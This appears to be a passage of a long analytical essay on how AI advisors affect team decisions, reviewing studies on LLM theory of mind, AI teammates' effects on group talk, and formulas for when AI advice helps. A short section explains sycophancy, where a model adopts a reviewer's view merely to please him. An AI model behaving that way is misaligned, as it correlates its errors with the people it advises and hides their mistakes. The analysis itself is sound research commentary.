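*SimpleToM* (2024) introduced a test that separates them. In an engineering version of its stories, someone has switched off the retry feature in the test environment, and the on-call engineer hasn't seen the setting. The model is asked whether she knows about it, what she will do when the tests pass, and whether that was reasonable. Leading models of the time usually answered the first question correctly but struggled with the other two.

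*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured the gap between recognising what people know and predicting what they will do in three small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew in 99.4% of stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model usually predicted that people would act on facts they didn't have. Reminding it of the person's state of mind raised its accuracy to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using what it could already recognise. Worked examples improved its predictions of behaviour but worsened its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable.

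Those are small models, but larger ones have shown a similar gap. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Most could identify from a conversation what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. The researchers then hid the conversation, gave each model only a description of the speaker's state of mind, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Most models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

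Yadav and colleagues describe the low scores as a basic deficit in reasoning. But the models did better as the researchers restored more of the conversation, which an AI advisor in a team's chat would normally have. The items were also hard for people to agree on, and the researchers kept only 54% of them. The human expert's score of 100% comes from a sample of 20 items. One model did well, so the gap isn't permanent, and newer models may have closed more of it.

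A model can also give sensible answers without a consistent picture of how people think. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o about a man choosing between a nearby box of fruit and a basket fifty steps away, and then about a choice between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in ninety. The two problems have the same logic, but the second involves waiting instead of walking. GPT-4o's answers to each were mostly like a person's, but its predictions for one correlated with those for the other at only .48. When it had to infer what the man liked, the correlation was .18. The researchers ran the test in November 2024, and the result may not hold for newer models.

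None of this research measures how an AI behaves in a meeting. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that talk with several people at once, reports that researchers test theory of mind on artificial data that doesn't resemble real group conversation. The research still suggests a practical precaution. An AI advisor may know that the on-call engineer hasn't seen the bank's logs and yet propose a plan that depends on her having read them, so an engineer can add a sentence reminding it that she hasn't.

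### What a responsive colleague does

"Socially responsive" covers several abilities, and an AI can have some without the others. Noticing who is silent is the easiest, because software can count messages. It's harder to tell whether a silent person agrees, has nothing to add or knows something the others don't.

Westby and Riedl built a program to address this last problem. They used records of 29 teams of five people solving an invented art theft by text chat. The task was a hidden profile, in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that they hold privately. Each player had one clue that everyone had and one that nobody else had. The program estimated what each player believed and what that player's teammates believed, and updated the estimates with every message. It could then find moments when a player probably knew something that a teammate didn't. In a simulation,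 sharing clues at those moments raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, while sharing at random moments raised it to 79%. This suggests that part of what we call social skill can come from keeping track of who knows what, although no real team received any prompts and the researchers had to translate the messages into a form the program could use.

An AI advisor can detect doubt only if it can recognise the signs and has access to the conversation. If the on-call engineer types "I guess that's fine", a current model could probably recognise the hesitation. But an advisor that receives only the code and the test results will miss her message, and it will also miss her pause if the team talks around a table.

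A colleague also shows how sure they are. In trials before their main study, Zheng and colleagues' AI stated its conclusions so firmly that people took them for reference answers. The researchers then made it speak less certainly when the underlying model had low confidence. One teacher, who had hesitated between two essays, noticed that the AI wasn't sure about them either. Such signals help only if the AI is right more often when it sounds sure. If it says "probably" about every release, the team can't use its wording to decide which one to check.

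The AI does not bear the consequences either. If the retry feature charges customers twice on Saturday, the on-call engineer loses a night's sleep, so her saying she is comfortable with the release carries weight that the AI's approval does not. But people with something at stake may also argue for what suits them. One of the teachers said that in ordinary meetings colleagues defended their own students' essays, and others admitted to giving way to senior teachers. These teachers found that the discussion with the AI stayed closer to the essays.

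Making an AI more responsive doesn't necessarily improve results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers in a video game with an AI partner. One version of the AI inferred what the person was trying to do and adjusted its actions, and the other didn't. People understood the first version better and felt that it understood them, but their scores were not significantly higher. Pairs that could send messages in both directions did worse than the others, probably because typing takes time in a fast game. An engineering team has more time to read and write, but it shouldn't treat a feeling of being understood as a sign that the advice is good.

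### Agreeing to please

Unlike a good teammate, Zheng and colleagues' AI could not change its mind in response to a good argument. The teachers called it rigid because it rarely took in what they said. It could change its ranking only if it was unsure and the others disagreed. It then asked whether it should switch, and did so if everyone said yes. This happened in one group, which then voted unanimously. Because the AI had followed the teachers' agreement without weighing their reasons, the unanimous vote contained no more evidence than the two teachers' own opinions.

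Today's language models can respond to arguments, but they may also give way when no one has made one. Researchers call this sycophancy, or agreeing in order to please. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. If an AI adopts the reviewer's view merely because he sounds confident, the team is worse off.

We can work out how much worse with some invented numbers. Suppose the reviewer judges 80 of 100 releases correctly, the AI judges 85 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If he asks for its view without giving his own, they will both be right on 68 releases and both wrong on three, so they will be right on 96% of the 71 releases where they agree. The AI will also contradict him on 17 of his 20 mistakes.

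Now suppose the reviewer opens with "I think this is fine" or "I'd hold this one", and half the time the AI repeats his opinion. They agree on more releases, 85.5 on average, but are right on only 74 of these, or 87%. The AI contradicts him on only eight or nine of his 20 mistakes. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 82.5%, so the team could easily overlook the problem. Most of the damage comes from error correlation, because the AI now shares many of the reviewer's mistakes.

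The reviewer can reduce the risk by asking the AI for its advice before he gives his own view. A more rigid AI would at least have given advice that didn't depend on his view.

### The social skill may have to come from people

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied how well people understand an AI, rather than how well it understands them. They analysed 11,008 answers from an earlier experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with help from a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

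To separate skill from luck with easy questions, Riedl and Weidmann used a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question has a difficulty for each situation. When ability equals difficulty, the person's chance of answering correctly is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

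People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over people alone augmentation. The results also meet Vaccaro and colleagues' definition of synergy, because people working with either model also beat that model alone. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

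Conversation may be part of the reason. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment with 1,621 people, in which the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but people couldn't reply. People gained only when the AI was right, and on every question it got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so we can't attribute the whole difference to conversation.

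The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. The two abilities correlated at .34, or at .64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. To find out what else mattered, Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to score people's messages to the chatbot for theory of mind. A high score meant the person seemed to keep track of what information the AI had and what it could do, and wrote accordingly.

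These scores predicted how well people did with the AI better than how well they did alone. The estimated link with solo performance was .40 (95% interval −.16 to .99), so it could be zero. The link with AI-assisted performance was stronger by .65 (95% interval .02 to 1.26). A narrower scoring method gave a larger difference, 1.53, and again no clear link to solo performance. The chatbot also gave better responses on questions where a person showed more theory of mind than they usually did. General experience with chatbots can't easily explain that, since it hardly changes from one question to the next.

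There are good reasons to be cautious. The first interval for the difference barely excludes zero. The interval for solo performance includes a substantial link, so the study doesn't rule out that theory of mind helps people working alone. Theory-of-mind scores correlated only modestly (.22) with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability doesn't explain. Human raters found the same messages hard to score, and a single rater's scores were very unreliable. Because the theory-of-mind scores come from the messages, they may partly measure clear writing. The link to response quality became stronger when Riedl and Weidmann controlled for length, spelling and complexity, but they acknowledge that the study can't establish a cause.

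One of their control measures showed that the more people reworded the original question, the worse the chatbot's response tended to be. Pasting in the exam question often worked well because it already contained everything needed to answer it. The payment team has no such text, so someone has to realise that the AI hasn't seen the bank's real responses and then tell it about them. Theory of mind could matter more in such cases, though nobody measured it there.

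If the finding holds up, the argument from human groups applies differently to AI. A team of people benefits when its members understand each other. With an AI advisor, the benefit may depend on how well the people understand the AI, because it adapts less to them. Riedl and Weidmann suspect that only the people were adapting in their data, but both chatbots date from 2024, so newer ones may differ. They also didn't give anyone the eyes test, so it's unclear whether it measures the skill of understanding an AI. A programmer could be good at guessing what a model lacks but bad at noticing that a colleague is worried.

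The study paired one person with one AI, so it doesn't show whose skill matters when a team consults one. If one engineer questions the AI in front of the other three, that engineer's skill may be enough for all four. But if each of them asks privately, the least skilled could bring a bad answer to the meeting.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The claim that an unresponsive AI will lower a team's performance doesn't follow from the studies of human groups. Some narrower predictions do follow, or at least fit them and the evidence on AI:

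1. An AI advisor harms joint judgement when it leads people to share less of what they know. The number of messages it writes makes little difference otherwise.
2. Teams whose members read each other well keep their advantage after they add an AI advisor, because they still have to draw out what each person knows.
3. With the same AI, teams gain more if the people who question it are good at working out what it knows and what it lacks. Technical ability alone doesn't predict this gain.
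4. An AI's score on tests of emotion or theory of mind says little about how much it improves a team's decisions.
5. Of two equally accurate AI advisors, the one that forms its answer before it learns the team's opinion helps more.

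## How does an AI advisor change the way team members talk to each other?

An AI advisor can change a team's decision even if nobody follows its advice, because it can change what the engineers tell each other. Suppose the payment team's reviewer wonders whether the bank ever takes a customer's money and then fails to reply. He might have asked this in the meeting, where the on-call engineer would have answered, but if the team has an AI he may ask it instead, and she never hears the question. Several experiments have tested how people talk when an AI takes part. They bear on the prediction that an AI does harm when it leads people to share less of what they know, but most of them measured the conversation and not the quality of the decision.

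### Adding an AI or replacing a colleague

A typical experiment compares teams of three people with teams of two people and an AI. This measures the effect of replacing a colleague with an AI, but an engineering team that adopts an advisor usually keeps all its members.

Whether an AI joins a team or replaces one of its engineers matters because it affects how many pairs of people can talk to each other. Four engineers form six pairs, and adding an AI leaves all six. If the AI replaces one of the engineers, only three pairs are left, and the team also loses whatever that engineer knew. In a group of three, replacing one person reduces the number of human pairs from three to one.

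When an AI replaces a human teammate, counting only replies between humans can make the remaining people look less attentive to each other even if their behaviour hasn't changed. A student who replies equally often to each of her two partners sends all her replies to people if both partners are human, but only half if one is an AI. A researcher counting replies between humans would see a 50% drop.

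In the main experiments so far, researchers have either replaced a person with an AI or given every team an AI and varied what it said. A cleaner test would take teams of four people, give half the teams an AI, and compare what the people said in each group.

### The AI's words and topics carry over

Every participant in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) used an AI. In the first study, 97 people, mostly students, used GPT-4o to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the AI either warm, often using the word "sorry", or formal, often using "regarding". Each person then talked about the work face to face for about five minutes with an experimenter who didn't know which version they had used.

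The researchers counted how many words in each utterance had also appeared in that person's exchange with the AI. Because some words, such as "please", come up whatever the AI's style, they repeated the count using the AI exchange of somebody from the other group. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words, a statistically significant but small difference of about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper puts it at roughly one extra word in a typical utterance of 20 words, which is several times what these averages show. Nobody made a decision in this study, and the listener was an experimenter rather than a teammate.

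The second study was closer to a team meeting. Twenty teams of three or four people, 69 in all, spent 40 minutes on a video call working out which arrangements of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. The "AI" assistant was a set of recordings that played at fixed intervals and couldn't respond to anyone. Half the teams heard useful hints, and the other half heard misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice was also human-sounding for half the teams and robotic for the rest.

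When the assistant named an important part of the puzzle, teams' use of its term for that part rose by an average of 6 percentage points, and by 15 points when the assistant gave useful hints in a human voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. Teams that heard useless hints largely ignored its terms for the important parts, but their use of its terms for minor details rose by about 11 points. Most participants didn't trust the assistant, and 77% didn't see it as a member of the team.

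For the payment team, the AI's choice of topic matters more than its choice of words. If its recommendation opens with three paragraphs on test coverage, the engineers may spend most of their meeting on that and never get to the bank. Opening with the bank would help them by drawing their attention there instead. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar influence. The first colleague to speak presumably would too. Their main results don't cover whether the teams solved the puzzle, so we can't tell whether the shift in attention helped.

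The researchers also counted how often people said "we", as a sign of how united a team was. Teams that got useless hints from a human-sounding voice rarely said it, while teams that got them from a robotic voice seemed to unite against the assistant. But only five teams heard each combination of voice and hints, so a few talkative people could have produced this pattern.

### AI teammates that talk too much

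Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, compared 37 groups of three students with 37 groups of two students and a GPT-4 agent. Each group had 20 minutes to agree, by text chat, on how useful 15 items would be for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. The agent wrote messages about three times as long as the students' messages, although its instructions asked for short ones. Software that analyses word choice gave the agent 76 out of 100 for the language of leadership, compared with 47 for the students who worked with it. The agent also repeated itself more and contributed less new information per message.

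In many groups the agent led the discussion. It proposed categories, set priorities and kept asking the students to agree, and they often did so in a few words. It was worse at picking up social cues. When one student typed "fire" to praise the group's work, the agent took the word literally and explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

The students didn't clearly pay less attention to each other, however. The software also estimates how closely a person's messages follow on from what others have said. Students scored .092 in groups with an AI and .080 in all-human groups, a difference that could be chance. Those who worked with the AI used more socially oriented words. Choi and colleagues conclude that they were also more polite, but the difference in politeness wasn't significant. The tests on word choice treat every message as independent evidence, although each student wrote many,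 so even the significant differences are less certain than they look. Choi and colleagues analysed only the communication and don't report how good the rankings were.

All five of these researchers also worked on *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by Nixon, Choi and colleagues, which reports more harm. It compared 16 groups of two students and an AI with 17 groups of three students. Each group had an 18-minute text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, with a fixed personality and the name "Clever Lamarr".

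*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, by the consultant Scott Graffius (2026), summarises a study in which the AI talked more than anyone else while adding the least new information. Students in groups with the AI responded less to each other than students in all-human groups did, and they reported less belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.

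Graffius accepts these findings for the conditions tested but argues that the title claims too much. The groups with an AI had one fewer person, which by itself changes how people take part. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may have made students feel less valued, or students who already felt uncomfortable may have said less and left it more room to talk. The sample was small, with only three men in the groups with an AI. The study had no strong measure of decision quality, which would be hard to devise for a moral dilemma.

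Two studies by largely the same researchers reached different results on whether people respond less to each other when an AI joins. The one that found no significant difference had more than twice as many groups. In *Coordinating Minds*, another randomised experiment with students, all-human teams reported more mutual learning than teams with an AI and said they had considered ideas more inclusively. These impressions may partly reflect what the students expected of an AI.

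Both studies found the AI wordy and repetitive, but newer models may be better teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests current models on teamwork and finds that the best ones rarely give in when a teammate pushes for something unsafe. One failure it lists is never mentioning that a teammate quietly needs help. The payment team would need an AI that avoids a similar failure by speaking up when it notices the on-call engineer's "I guess that's fine".

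### Encouragement and disagreement

An AI's manner can matter as much as how much it talks. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people recruited online into groups of three for ten-minute text chats. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AIs. Each AI was either supportive, encouraging people and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and arguing for alternatives. Nobody knew that a teammate might be an AI, and people recognised the AIs only 31% of the time.

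Afterwards, participants rated their group's psychological safety, the sense that people can admit mistakes or raise problems without the group holding it against them. Trained raters who didn't know which groups included an AI scored the quality of the discussion. With two people and one contrarian AI, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups, and discussion quality was 0.86 lower. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and made no significant difference to safety.

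Yan and colleagues also measured performance by having everyone do a task alone before and after the discussion. One of the tasks was to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, and the rankings were compared with experts' ranking. People who had talked with one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups (95% interval 0.50 to 1.19), even though both the participants and the raters thought this AI made the discussion worse. People who had talked with one supportive AI showed no significant extra improvement.

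Disagreement may have made people reconsider their choices. But the exercise is well known, so the AI may already have had many of the answers, and a contrarian AI would have had more chances to correct people. The other results don't settle which explanation is right. People who each worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups, but those who worked with two contrarian AIs didn't improve significantly more. Each of those arrangements had only about 30 people. There was no significant benefit in a creative task or an ethical one.

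The study measured each person's opinion after the discussion rather than a joint judgement, and the groups never met again. The loss of psychological safety could matter more in a lasting team. If an AI criticises everything the on-call engineer says in a meeting, the team may make a better decision that day but hear less from her over the next month. But she might mind the criticism less than these participants did, since she would know it came from software.

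### Is less social talk a loss?

Social talk takes time, so a team that does less of it may just be getting more work done. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, provide the best evidence for this. They randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another person or a GPT-4o agent, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, much as a human partner could.

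In Ju and Aral's study, people who made ads with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people who worked with a human partner. Their share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher, and their share of social or emotional messages was 11 points lower. They also produced 50% more ads per person, although two people together still produced more than one person with an AI. Independent raters preferred the text from human-AI pairs but the images from all-human pairs. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from both kinds of pair performed about equally well.

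When two people worked together, a person whose share of social messages was 10 percentage points higher typically produced about 0.4 more ads, compared with an average of about four. With an AI partner, the share of social messages had almost no relationship to the number of ads, and a higher share was associated with lower quality. These are correlations, and pairs may chat more when the work is going well. Still, they suggest that friendly messages don't help when working with an AI but may help when working with a person.

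This supports the time-saving view only for talk between a person and an AI. The people with an AI partner had no human colleague in the task, so the experiment can't show whether colleagues talk less to each other once an AI joins them. The payment team's four engineers would still have each other to talk to, and some of their social talk is useful. For example, when the on-call engineer complains about her ruined Saturday night, the others may find out that the bank's system failed.

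People are also poor judges of how well their team is working, which supports the time-saving view. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* tested teams in a simulated emergency-response exercise. Teams that mixed people and AIs scored higher than all-human teams, and members' sense of how well they thought together didn't predict the score. So if meetings feel colder after a team starts using an AI, that doesn't show that its decisions are worse.

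### From conversation to decision

Worse conversation and worse results can also occur together without one causing the other. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Ten teams were all human. In the other twelve, two people flew with "Alice", an expert human whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. The teams with Alice talked less and passed through fewer rings.

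Talking less can't fully explain why the teams with Alice flew worse, because they also did worse in the trials where the rules banned all talking. The two sets of teams may also have differed in other ways, since Qin and colleagues ran the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the teams with Alice.

The table lists the three experiments that measured both talk and results. Each row compares groups that included an AI, or a supposed AI, with all-human groups.

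| Experiment | Talk | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, contrarian AI | Lower quality, less psychological safety | Better individual survival rankings |
| Yan and colleagues, supportive AI | Higher quality | No significant difference |
| Ju and Aral | More about the task, less social | More ads per person, better text, worse images |
| Qin and colleagues | Less of it | Fewer rings passed |

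The quality of the talk is not a reliable guide to the quality of the result. However, none of these tasks depended on one person telling the others something they didn't know, which is when conversation should matter most. Everyone who ranked the survival items had read the same description of the crash, whereas on the payment team only the on-call engineer has seen how the bank fails.

An AI could keep a team member's knowledge out of the discussion by answering questions that colleagues would otherwise have asked her. She may also keep a doubt to herself because the AI's confident recommendation makes it seem foolish, or because arguing with the recommendation would prolong the meeting. Or the AI may steer the conversation towards other topics, as the recorded voice did in the treasure-chest puzzle.

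We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much harm this could do. Suppose that 20 of every 100 releases have a fault that only one engineer knows about and that the AI can't detect. Without an AI, she mentions it unprompted 60% of the time. When she doesn't, someone's question brings it out half the time. The team therefore learns of 12 faults unprompted and another four through questions, or 16 in all.

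Suppose that with the AI she speaks up 50% of the time, and that questions bring out only 30% of the rest. The team learns of ten faults unprompted and three through questions, 13 in all. If the team always holds back a release with a known fault, it now lets through three more faulty releases in every 100. The AI would have to prevent at least three other mistakes to make up for them. Measuring the AI's accuracy wouldn't reveal this harm, because the missing information was never in its recommendation.

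An experiment could test this directly by giving teams a hidden-profile task, like the art-theft task, with and without an AI, and recording which private facts came up in the discussion. It would also need to score the final decision, since the team may hear a fact and still ignore it.

### Asking the AI before a colleague

Engineers can also use an AI outside meetings, for questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. The students in Choi and colleagues' study did something similar within their chats. They used the AI for secretarial tasks, asking it to repeat the list or put the items in order, but they also asked it to confirm whether an item was important. Choi and colleagues observed that these students did less of the reasoning themselves. Since neither partner had special knowledge of the moon, the students may have lost little by asking the AI instead of each other.

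Some work may lose little from such a switch. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that in an experiment at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. Unlike the students, engineers often have colleagues who know things that no document contains.

When a reviewer asks the on-call engineer whether the bank can fail halfway through a payment, he gets an answer, and she learns that someone is about to release a change that depends on the answer. She might bring up a problem he hadn't thought to ask about. If he asks the AI instead, he may get an equally good answer, but she doesn't learn about the release.

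Asking the AI also has benefits. She isn't interrupted, and he can ask basic questions he would have been embarrassed to ask her. An engineer who would otherwise have asked nobody is better off asking the AI. Whether a team is worse off when colleagues ask each other fewer questions therefore depends on which questions they have stopped asking. Few people need to know that somebody forgot the syntax of a command, but the on-call engineer needs to know that the reviewer is unsure about the bank. He can keep most of the benefit by posting his question and the AI's answer in the team's channel, where she can correct any mistakes.

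## How accurate must the advice be, and how well must people judge it?

Even if every engineer says what they know, the team still has to decide what to do with the AI's recommendation. The decision usually stays the same when the AI agrees with the team, but when it disagrees, the team has to work out who is wrong. The value of the advice therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how well people can tell when it is.

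### A formula for advised decisions

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put this into a formula for decisions with two possible answers:

accuracy with advice = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

pH is the share of decisions that people get right on their own, and pAI is the share the AI gets right on its own. The hit rate (HR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is how often they switch when they were right and the AI is wrong.

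Each term is one way to end up with the right answer. In the first, people and AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but people keep their own correct answer. In the third, people are wrong but accept the AI's correction. The formula has no term for cases where both are wrong, because it assumes that nobody then finds the right answer.

Berger and colleagues estimated that, on average, people who were wrong followed correct advice 34% of the time (the hit rate), and people who were right followed incorrect advice 20% of the time (the false-alarm rate).

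We can apply these rates to the payment team, which is right on 80 of 100 releases without advice, while the AI is right on 85. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 68 releases. Only the team is right on another 12, and it keeps its answer on 9.6 of them. Only the AI is right on 17, and the team switches to the AI's answer on 5.8 of them. In total, the advised team is right on 83.4 releases, so the 83% we assumed earlier was realistic.

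### How good the AI has to be

Advice makes people more accurate if it corrects more mistakes than it causes:

(1 − pH)·pAI·HR > pH(1 − pAI)·FAR

This is easier to use when we write it in terms of odds, meaning the number of right decisions for each wrong one. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4. Rearranged, the condition says that advice beats people alone if

HR / FAR > people's odds / AI's odds

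A second condition tells us when the combination beats the AI alone. People improve on the AI when they rightly overrule it, and they do worse than the AI when they wrongly overrule it. The combination therefore wins if

(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > AI's odds / people's odds

Neither condition appears in Berger and colleagues' paper, but both follow from their formula.

With the measured rates, the left side is 1.7 in the first condition and 1.21 in the second. For people who are right 80% of the time, advice starts to help once the AI is right about 70% of the time. Synergy ends when the AI is right about 83% of the time, and above that, people who keep the final say do worse than the AI would alone.

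| AI alone | People with advice | Against people alone (80%) | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.7% | Worse | Better |
| 70% | 80.0% | Equal | Better |
| 80% | 82.2% | Better | Better |
| 85% | 83.4% | Better | Worse |
| 95% | 85.7% | Better | Worse |
| 100% | 86.8% | Better | Worse |

An AI can therefore help people who are more accurate than it is, as long as they are selective about when to follow it. But people who can't tell good advice from bad, and so accept both equally often, never achieve synergy. They gain from an AI that is more accurate than they are, but they would gain more by always following it.

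As the last row of the table shows, even a perfect AI would raise people's accuracy only to 86.8%, because they would reject two-thirds of its corrections. To beat an AI that is right 95% of the time, people with a false-alarm rate of 20% would need a hit rate of at least 83%, more than twice the measured rate.

One of the two assumptions behind these thresholds is that people and the AI make unrelated errors. If the AI also made half of the team's 20 mistakes, the range in which the combination outperforms either alone would shrink from 70–83% to 73–82%.

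The other assumption is that the two rates stay the same as the AI improves. People would probably accept more advice from an AI they had learned to trust, which would raise both rates. The 34% and 20% also come from studies of individuals rather than teams, mostly using older AI systems trained for a single task. For four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer the rates by comparing people who got advice with people who didn't. The thresholds therefore show how accuracy and judgement interact, but 83% isn't a fixed limit for teams.

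### Independent judgements instead of advice

Since people are poor at judging advice, Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that doesn't require them to judge it. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary advice in ten datasets from earlier studies, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. In four datasets, doctors had examined skin lesions or videos of colonoscopies. In the others, participants had judged whether a video was fake, a headline true, a hotel review genuine, a beer or book review favourable, or an offender likely to be arrested again. The researchers simulated the new procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI, so nobody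 had followed it in practice.

The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but it required a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain comes from how the two approaches settle disagreements. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and disagreed with the first person. People who received advice switched to the correct answer in 34% of these cases, while the second person in the tree chose it in 71%. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and disagreed. People who received advice kept their correct answer in 80% of these, while the second person chose it in only 47%. In total, the tree settles about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with about 17.5 for advice.

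But a team would also get 21 right by siding with the AI in every disagreement. The second person doesn't seem to be much better than people with advice at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Psychologists measure this ability with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The average rates give a d′ of 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for the second person. The larger difference is that the second person ends up on the AI's side far more often, whether it is right or wrong. This helps because the AI is right in most disagreements.

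The drop from 71% to 47% also shows that the errors weren't independent. If they had been, the second person would have been equally accurate in both kinds of disagreement. Cases that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

Part of the gain may come from consulting a second person, since people with advice decided alone. A companion study, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), reports that on six datasets the tree beat a majority vote of three people without AI by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. So the AI's independent answer does contribute something. A fairer test, which neither study ran, would also give a second opinion to the people who receive advice. The AI alone beat the tree on all six datasets.

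The tree fails when people are bad at the task. People without AI spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, so asking a second person was little better than tossing a coin. The AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw its answers and knew how accurate it was beat the tree by 6 points.

Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of advice that came with an explanation or other extra information. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three, all on hotel reviews. This result is weaker than it seems because three of those 11 versions showed people only an explanation, such as highlighted words, without the AI's answer.

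The second person's accuracy also matters. The tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points when that person was among the most accurate third, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice when they were among the least accurate third. On the payment team, the reviewer and the AI could judge each release separately, with the on-call engineer deciding when they differ. The reviewer would have to form her view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

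### Results before and after 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 shows that how well people perform with AI depends heavily on whether the people or the AI are more accurate. Across all 370 comparisons, people with AI scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below the better of people alone or AI alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

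When people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When people had to choose among fixed options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better, though this gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

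Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also judge advice better, which could explain the first split. The formula suggests a simpler reason, that people who are more accurate than the AI have more correct answers of their own to add, even if everybody judges advice equally well. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how well they used advice.

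The hypothesis may still hold for some tasks, such as identifying birds, where people and the AI together were right 90% of the time. With the average hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20%, the formula gives only 81%, the same as people alone. People must have judged the advice on birds unusually well, because reaching 90% would have required a hit rate of around 81% and a false-alarm rate of around 10%, if their errors and the AI's were independent.

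These results are now mainly of historical interest, because few of the experiments used language models. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, found a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations across 54 experiments, but this drops to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Consistent with the first condition, people gained a lot from an AI that was better than they were and little from one that was worse. However, the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear long after the models they test.

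*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did much better than they did. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A stronger AI also makes fewer mistakes for people to catch. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general and expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. On the questions used for the final comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time.

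The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. Given the accuracy of the AI and of the people, the AI must have been right and the people wrong on about 28%. People with a false-alarm rate of 20% would have needed a hit rate of about 74% to beat the AI. Xu and colleagues tried using the human answer when the AI's confidence was low and the AI's answer otherwise, but the best version scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone.

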